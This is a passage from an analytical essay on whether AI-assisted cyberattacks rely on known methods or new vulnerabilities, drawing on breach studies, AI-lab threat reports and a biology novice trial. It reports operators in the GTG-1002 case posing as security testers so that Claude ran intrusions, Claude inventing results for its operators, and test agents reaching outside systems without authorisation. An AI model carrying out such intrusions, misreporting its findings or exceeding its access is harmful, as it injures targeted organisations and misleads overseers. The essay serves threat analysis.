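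On the page with the study by Xiao and colleagues, Anthropic also announces two attacks by Claude on cryptographic methods. One seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other is a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. The shortened version exists for research, so the second attack doesn't put anyone's data at risk. It may still be the more interesting result here, because finding a new way to attack a much-studied cipher is closer to developing a new technique than finding another missing check would be. Its significance depends on how outside cryptographers assess it and how much of the idea came from Claude.

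### Whole networks and official thresholds

A single exploit is seldom enough for an attacker to reach their goal. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, therefore builds simulated computer networks called ranges. An agent starts inside the network with a goal and must find and carry out the whole attack by itself. One range requires 32 steps in a row. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of the model in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, luck alone would produce a gain at least that large about 18% of the time. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done.

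The institute's designers put the weaknesses into these networks, so the ranges mostly test whether a model knows a broad set of established methods and can keep a long plan on track. If every step were equally hard and had to succeed the first time, an agent would need to get about 96% of the steps right to finish 3 attempts in 10, and about 98% to finish 6 in 10. A model could therefore double its success rate on a range like this by becoming slightly more reliable, without learning any new techniques.

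OpenAI gives zero-days a larger role in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which precautions a model needs. In the 2025 version, a model rates High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model rates Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies given only a broad goal.

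Finding vulnerabilities thus counts at both levels, which differ in how hard the targets are and how little help the model needs. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, its first model to reach that level. The rating does not show whether Astra can invent techniques, because a model can meet the zero-day condition with exploits built entirely from known techniques.

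## Records of real attacks: new vulnerabilities or known methods

Only records of real intrusions can test the claim that misuse rests mostly on known recipes, because the claim is about what attackers gain from AI in practice. Laboratory tests show what a model could do for an attacker.

### How intruders get in

The telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of data breaches, drawing on its own cases and those of incident-response firms, law enforcement and industry. According to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), the latest edition covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. In 31% of them, the intruder first got in by exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% in the previous edition. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that, for the first time in the study's 19 years, stolen credentials such as passwords were no longer the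 most common way in.

Stolen credentials were the first step in only 13% of breaches, but Passwork, a company that sells password software, points out that they appeared at some stage in 39%. A count of first steps leaves out credentials that attackers steal and use after getting in some other way.

Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on a different sample, more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins for clients. Exploits started 32% of the intrusions, voice phishing (tricking an employee by telephone) 11%, and e-mail phishing 6%. These shares cover only the cases in which investigators could identify the way in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. They also depend heavily on the target. SecurityWeek reports that voice phishing accounted for 23% of break-ins to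 cloud services and exploits for only 6%.

Exploits account for just under a third of cases in both studies. That figure combines known vulnerabilities (N-days) with previously unknown ones (zero-days), and the claim that known methods predominate depends on how many there are of each.

The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a public list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. It adds a flaw when the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence of an attack, and users can do something to protect themselves. Each flaw counts once, whether it hit one company or ten thousand. The list doesn't record how attackers learned of each flaw. Known flaws can stay useful to attackers because many go unfixed. According to Positive Technologies, the organisations in Verizon's study had completely fixed only 26% of the listed vulnerabilities.

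Most attackers have little need for new flaws because so many old ones are still open. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers think that organisations' failure to keep up with patching explains the rise in exploitation better than AI does, although they expect new models to make the problem worse. Mandiant's investigators similarly wrote in *M-Trends 2026* that most successful intrusions in 2025 still came from "human and systemic failures", and they did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI".

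Zero-days are fewer, but a single one can do a great deal of damage. According to SecurityWeek, the malware Mandiant saw most often in 2025 was a program the criminal group Cl0p used in its attacks on Oracle's business software. Cl0p began exploiting a flaw in that software before Oracle released a patch.

The number of zero-days in use also seems to be rising. Google counted 90 that attackers exploited in 2025, or seven to eight a month. There were 22 in August 2026 alone, according to Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026), which also reports that vulnerability disclosures and exploitation both nearly doubled between January and August. August may have been an unusual month, and the two zero-day counts may use different methods. If the methods match, the number of exploited zero-days grew faster than exploitation as a whole.

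Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit vulnerabilities, and which kinds they find. But many of those people are defenders, and part of the rise in disclosures must come from scans like Anthropic's. Each disclosure gives attackers another N-day to work on, and monthly totals can't separate that effect from attackers using AI to find zero-days themselves.

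### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

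The human operators chose the targets and posed as security testers. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to spies. During this work, the operators' main job was to approve the move from one stage to the next. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

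The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools such as scanners and password crackers, and its own software mainly connected them to Claude. Anthropic describes "minimal reliance on proprietary tools or advanced exploit development" and identifies no new vulnerability in any software product.

Yet Anthropic also writes that the AI "autonomously discovered vulnerabilities" in its targets. Both statements can be true, because many flaws exist only in one organisation's own website or settings. If the hotel had written its own check-in program, nobody outside would have published the missing length check. The burglar would have found something new, but the flaw would get no CVE number and would never reach CISA's list. Such finds count against the strict recall-only claim. They are weak evidence against the looser one, because website testers have known about the type of error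 in Anthropic's example for years.

Claude also made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. A password is easy to check by trying it on the target's login page, but it is harder to tell whether a stolen document matters.

### What attackers usually ask for

Most other recorded misuse is less ambitious. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), from Google's threat-intelligence group, reported that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains and were using malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. But in February 2026, Google was still mainly describing productivity gains from using AI to research targets, deceive people and write malware. In May, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) ranked research and troubleshooting first among attackers' uses of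 language models, as they are for everyone else. Happe and Cito had found a broadly similar pattern in the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published up to mid-2025.

The largest sample comes from Anthropic, which studied 832 accounts it had banned for cybersecurity misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated checks and its own investigations. The most common use was making attack tools such as malware, which 67.3% of the accounts did, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, and somebody who asks for malware is probably easier to catch than somebody who asks for a code review.

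Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the company's most notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One criminal, linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. He used these, along with keys stolen from programmers' accounts, to get into most of the organisations he is confirmed to have breached. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to rewrite its malware whenever a security product detected it. The group also redirected the wi-fi traffic of hotel guests, a method Microsoft had described in July 2026.

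Neither case needed a new vulnerability, but AI helped both attackers considerably. Anthropic reports that ShinyHunters affiliates went from a stolen key to full control of one victim's cloud systems in about three hours. This is the kind of uplift the predominance claim describes. The size of the uplift is uncertain because nobody knows how long the same people would have taken without AI.

Anthropic describes the attacks as familiar and says none depended on an entirely novel technique. It also warns that the cases are not typical of misuse, because it chose the most notable and novel ones. If even those cases mostly involved stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched machines, ordinary cases are unlikely to contain more new vulnerabilities.

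Some state groups have made more use of known flaws. Google saw the North Korean group APT45 send a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. Other attackers experimented with an add-on that supplies a model with over 85,000 old cases from WooYun, a Chinese platform where researchers reported bugs until 2016. The add-on is meant to help the model find errors in new code that it would otherwise miss, so it uses known patterns to look for vulnerabilities that nobody has reported.

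### Zero-days in attackers' hands

The same May report described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals made with AI. It was a short program to bypass two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password, in a popular web-based tool for managing computers. Several criminal groups had planned to use it on many victims at once. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks this may have prevented the attack. Mistakes by the criminals probably also interfered with it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

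Google has "high confidence" that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, but does not think the model was its own Gemini. Its published evidence is mostly the style of the exploit's code, which was tidy, like a textbook example, and full of explanatory comments. One comment gave the vulnerability an official-looking severity score. The flaw had not been reported, so the score was made up, and models often make up such details.

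This is good evidence that a model wrote the program, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a criminal could have found it by hand and then asked a model to write the code. Google's argument about discovery rests more on the type of error. The programmer had written a fixed exception into the login code, much like the hotel program that gives a staff key to anyone who ticks "night manager". Fuzzers tend to miss such errors because nothing crashes. Language models are good at detecting that an exception contradicts the purpose of the code around it, though a person reading the code could also notice this.

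The exploit also required a valid username and password, so even with a zero-day, the criminals would have depended on stolen credentials.

The evidence is better in a case from spring 2026, because Anthropic could see the attacker's sessions with Claude. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think-tanks. He used an undocumented timing error in WordPress, the widely used website software, to create an administrator account without a password. Claude helped him write and debug the exploit, which worked on at least four websites. Anthropic does not say whether he or Claude first noticed the error.

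The activist got into at least 14 of the 42 organisations on his list. If the four websites belonged to four different organisations, the new flaw accounts for at least 29% of those break-ins. The true share may be higher, because Anthropic calls the flaw his signature way in. One person's campaign is too little to generalise from, but it shows that a lone attacker using a publicly sold model has already used an undocumented vulnerability against real victims.

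A larger operation, which Anthropic calls GTG-10007, used AI agents to search for vulnerabilities around the clock. Its Chinese-speaking operators included two undergraduates. The agents examined the machine code of security products and network equipment, compared it with a collection of past flaws, and tested their guesses on copies in the group's own laboratory. The group confirmed several previously unknown vulnerabilities in one major security product and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month.

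This is guided search with an oracle, which even a model that only retrieves could do under Kambhampati's account. The group also tried to break into government equipment of the types its exploits targeted. But Anthropic does not report that any of the new vulnerabilities led to a successful break-in, and it links some of the group's intrusions to weak or stolen passwords. The case is strong evidence that attackers use AI to look for zero-days, but much weaker evidence that they have benefited from them.

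People have found and traded zero-days for decades, so an attacker having one is not in itself evidence that AI was used. Attackers knew about one SQLite vulnerability before Google found it with Big Sleep's help, but Google did not claim that the attackers had used AI to find it.

### An attacker that reads patches

In November 2026, Google announced what it considered a more important change. The main example in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), titled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, is a system Google calls exploit_agent. Google's researchers found it on a server left open to the internet. The system watched for security updates to popular website software, compared the old code with the new, wrote an exploit and attacked sites that had not updated, without waiting for human approval.

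Rediff describes this as an AI system that independently discovered and exploited vulnerabilities, which sounds like a system for finding zero-days. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* reports more precisely that the flaws were N-days. The server also held data stolen from victims, but Google does not establish that the system's exploits were used to steal it.

According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, Google also says attackers find AI more useful for N-days because they only have to read the versions before and after the patch and the vendor's notes, rather than search a whole program as they would for a zero-day. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, as saying that attackers mostly pursue "known, unfixed issues,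 just with much greater speed and scale".

This supports the predominance claim if a "known procedure" includes any attack on a known vulnerability. It supports the claim less if the term covers only attacks that somebody has written down, because a patch contains no attack and exploit_agent had to produce one. Anthropic's laboratory work on N-days had already shown that producing an attack can take a lot of skill.

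Attackers can also download much of the software they need. Rediff lists five open-source systems that coordinate several AI agents to find relatively simple vulnerabilities and write attack code. Google saw attackers use one of them, CAIRN, in intrusions that targeted American aerospace companies, among others. Days before Google's report, the FBI issued an alert about another, ARTEX, which attackers had used against organisations ranging from banks to government departments.

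In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed that agents they were testing had reached other organisations' real systems without authorisation. Those incidents are poor evidence of what attackers prefer, because no criminal chose the methods.

### What the record misses

The most skilled attackers probably appear least often in these records. Anthropic can see how people use Claude, and Google can see how they use Gemini, but neither can see how attackers use models that run on their own computers. exploit_agent used several such models, and Google learned of it only because its operator left the server exposed. A competent intelligence service is less likely to make that mistake. It may also save a zero-day for a few valuable targets, where investigators are less likely to find it. Mandiant's percentages also exclude intrusions when investigators can't work out how they began.

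AI use will also become harder to prove. An attacker can delete explanatory comments in seconds. As more programmers use AI for ordinary work, signs of AI in an exploit will become weaker evidence that AI found the vulnerability.

Access to the strongest models has been limited too. Anthropic found no misuse of its Mythos or Fable models in cyber operations. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get into a pre-release Claude model, and all failed. The attackers in Anthropic's cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the Opus models built far fewer exploits than Mythos Preview in laboratory tests. The recorded attacks therefore used weaker models than the ones that made the most impressive discoveries. Criminals may catch up when open models become as capable or someone steals access.

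Delays in the data support the same conclusion. Verizon's cases end in October 2025 and Mandiant's in December, months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to *M-Trends 2026*, intruders had typically been inside for 14 days before anyone detected them, and for 122 days in espionage cases. An espionage intrusion that began with a new zero-day in October 2026 might not appear in any report until well into 2027.

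Because of these gaps, the record is better evidence about ordinary criminals up to mid-2026 than about governments or what will happen next. For ordinary criminals, it supports quite well the claim that AI misuse relies mostly on known methods. The few cases with new vulnerabilities refute only the stronger claim that attackers never use AI to go beyond known ones.

### What would count against the predominance claim

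A rise in break-ins at organisations that install every patch promptly, along with logs or seized computers showing that AI had found the flaws, would be stronger evidence against the claim than a growing number of zero-days. More zero-days would not be enough on their own, since people may have found them without AI and used them on very few victims. Faster attacks on patched flaws would not count against the claim, however much damage they did, unless "known procedure" means only a published attack.

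The predominance claim is about what AI adds, so the share of all break-ins that use known methods is also the wrong measure. Suppose there were 1,000 break-ins a month before attackers had AI, 50 of them through zero-days, and there are 1,400 with AI, 270 of them through zero-days. If nothing else changed, AI added 400 break-ins, and 220 of those, or 55%, used zero-days. If every break-in also did equal harm, the predominance claim would be false, even though known methods still accounted for 81% of all break-ins.

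No published data allow this calculation for real attacks. Verizon and Mandiant could supply part of the missing data by reporting how many of their exploit cases each year began before a patch existed.

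## Whether the result applies outside software

People most often claim that misuse rests on known recipes when discussing biological and chemical weapons, not software. The discovery of new vulnerabilities counts against the general claim that language models only recall known information. But someone could still argue more narrowly that models infer new things about code and only retrieve what people have written about biology. How reasonable that argument is depends on why the models succeeded in software.

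### What makes software easy to search

An attacker can copy a hotel's check-in program to a laptop, where a model can read all of the code that determines what the program does. Nobody has a comparable description of a living cell, and even a complete genome isn't enough to predict how the cell will behave.

Attempts to find software flaws are also cheap. Anthropic's runs on OpenBSD cost about $20 each. A memory checker shows quickly and with near certainty whether an attempt triggered a memory error, and the crash message often includes the faulty line, which the model can use to direct its next search. If the program crashes, the attacker can restart it without anyone being hurt or noticing, and can run a hundred copies at once.

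These conditions don't hold everywhere in software. One mistake on a live network can alert the defenders, and a factory controller's software may run only on hardware the attacker doesn't own. Most of the vulnerabilities AI has found were in programs that the searcher could run and crash at will.

### What the same budget buys

Suppose two teams each have $100,000 (all figures here are invented). One searches a program for errors, and the other looks for something new in a laboratory, where each trial costs $5,000 and takes three weeks.

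| | Software | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $20 | $5,000 |
| Time for one attempt | 1 hour | 3 weeks |
| Attempts the budget buys | 5,000 | 20 |
| Attempts running at once | 100 | 5 |
| Time to use them all | 50 hours | 12 weeks |
| Chance of at least one success, if 1 attempt in 500 works | Over 99.9% | 4% |
| Success rate needed for an even chance | 1 in 7,200 | 1 in 29 |

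The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the success rate of a single attempt. To have the same chance as the software team, the laboratory team needs ideas that are about 250 times as likely to work. The formula slightly understates the laboratory team's chances because it treats attempts as independent, while good scientists learn from each failure.

False leads also take more time and money to rule out in a laboratory than in software. Heelan estimated that o3 produced about 50 bad reports for every good one, but he could check them by reading code. Testing 50 suggestions in the hypothetical laboratory would cost $250,000 and take 30 weeks.

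A tested procedure spares its user the attempts that failed for somebody else, which helps most when people can make only a few attempts. Laboratory work allows fewer attempts than software does, so known recipes should matter more there. This makes the claim that misuse rests mostly on known recipes more plausible for biology than for software.

### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

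Mathematics shares most of software's advantages. Problems and proofs are text, and a wrong proof does no physical damage. If a proof is written in the programming language Lean, a computer can also check every step with little effort.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced by a model it had not yet made public. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so about one in eleven led to a published result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total cost per result, including failures, was something like $1,100 to $11,000.

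About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. Lean can verify that a conclusion follows from the definitions someone typed in, but not that those definitions match the original question. For example, nobody has proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone typed "odd number" instead of "prime", Lean would accept a trivial proof, because any even number above 2 is 1 plus an odd number. Memory checkers have a similar limit, since they can't distinguish a harmless bug from a vulnerability.

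Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They saw little room for a mismatch in the best-known result, whose formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. That result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to how prime numbers are spaced. The 199-page paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, so even this result may be a new combination of known techniques.

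The manuscripts without Lean proofs are less certain. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. He considered only seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

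Asking another model to check a proof does not solve the problem, because if the model rejects the proof, either one could be wrong. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, which it called "a serious hallucination".

According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects errors, some perhaps serious, among the proofs not checked in Lean. If he is right about most of them, the model found many new results that no formal checker had approved. OpenAI also seems to have used Lean late in its earlier work on Navier–Stokes, a problem about fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about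 OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model spent about 88 hours developing its claimed solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17.

Simple trial and error also explains most of the results poorly. Searching through cases can find a counterexample, but only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples. The manuscripts are therefore better evidence of inference than a large count of software bugs is.

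OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. It has not published the problems the model failed to solve, though Sutherland thinks it should. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much filtering happened before the release, or whether the model could recognise its own good proofs.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Laboratory biology lacks nearly all of software's advantages. The best evidence about novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks between June and August 2025 to complete five tasks chosen to represent skills that somebody could misuse.

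The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants had safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three tasks that made up the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval is wide, ranging from a success rate with models about a quarter of the rate without them to one 2.6 times as high. Even if models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have failed to detect it about 64% of the time. Before the trial, the researchers had assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them.

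There were signs of a modest benefit. People with models did better on four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

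The trial is better evidence about the sufficiency claim than about discovery, because every task had a known solution. The internet group had search engines, textbooks and videos, but 71 of its 76 members didn't complete the core sequence. Documented procedures were not enough for most beginners to finish in eight weeks. That doesn't refute the claim, since five people succeeded and the tasks fell well short of causing harm. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some of the work.

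The models available in the trial included o3, which Heelan had used to find a new vulnerability in the Linux kernel. Heelan could recognise a bad report, but Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know when a model is wrong or what to ask next. Participants who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos can show manual technique.

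In software, an oracle (a test of whether the output works) can replace some expert judgment. The Anthropic engineers who found a working exploit in the morning didn't need to spot every mistake Mythos Preview had made overnight, provided the finished exploit ran. A novice in a laboratory has no equivalent test for most intermediate steps.

The models in the trial are now well out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer models make fewer errors and people may learn to use them better.

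### Whether inference carries over without a checker

One reason to expect the skill to carry over is that Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview specifically for security. The OpenAI researchers behind an earlier success at competition mathematics say in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that they similarly preferred general techniques to specialised mathematical tools. They hoped to improve reasoning on tasks that are hard to verify. If a model can work out how three harmless-looking features of an operating system interact, and can also prove new theorems, at least some of that ability would probably help with chemistry or biology.

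However, the software discoveries may have depended more on automated checkers than the finished results suggest. These checkers, or oracles, filtered most of the finds, and according to Kambhampati, checkers also shape a model during training. Code and mathematics provide huge numbers of problems whose answers a computer can check in seconds, while laboratory work provides far fewer. Even general training methods may therefore make models most skilled where checking is easy.

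Mathematics only partly answers this objection. The proofs produced without Lean suggest that a model can sometimes make a discovery without a checker, but if the model learned from checked problems, its skill may still come from that training.

Both arguments can be partly right. Inference affects how good a model's suggestions are, while the checker and the resources each attempt takes determine how many bad suggestions a person can tolerate. Outside software, the success rate per attempt therefore matters much more than the total number of discoveries.

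Heelan's success rates with o3 were 8% on a small part of the code and 1% on a larger part. With only 20 attempts, as in the hypothetical laboratory, the first rate would give an 81% chance of at least one success, and the second would give 18%. Nobody knows what the rate would be for a new problem in biology. But if models become more reliable, the cost of trials will offer less protection, even if trials never get cheaper.

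Researchers could measure this safely by choosing harmless laboratory problems with unpublished answers and allowing each model, say, 20 trials, with the same number for experts working without the model. Such a test would penalize wrong suggestions, which most of the software experiments do not do.

### How developers separate known weapons from novel ones

Anthropic's safety policy has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2). The *System Card* (2026), published with Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, describes CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

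Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. In July, it had also treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. Mythos Preview, the model that found the OpenBSD vulnerability, had probably reached CB-1 too, according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment from April.

These verdicts fit the idea that AI adds more danger in biology through known weapons than through new ones. They don't support the recall-only claim, because CB-2 tests whether a model can replace scarce experts. A model could infer many things that no document contains and still fall short of CB-2.

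According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's policy used to describe the CB-2 threshold in terms of helping moderately resourced teams that had expert support. To meet the revised threshold, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold seems higher, since a model could help such a team without being able to replace those specialists.

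OpenAI also rates a model High in biology if it could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create biological or chemical threats, according to a company definition BGR quoted in June 2025. OpenAI placed o3 below that level, but its *Safety overview* (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra at the higher Critical level in cybersecurity.

The companies set each threshold separately, and Critical in cybersecurity may not be as demanding as CB-2, so the gap between these ratings may not show how much harder discovery is in biology. Developers can also measure the cyber skill much better, since they can give a model a real program and see whether its exploit works. Nobody can responsibly test CB-2 by having a model develop a weapon, so Anthropic relies on partial substitutes. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the Mythos 5.1 verdict, notes that the verdict depends heavily on evaluations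 that take a lot of human work. Slow, uncertain checks make it harder for a model to discover something new in biology and for the developer to notice when a model can.
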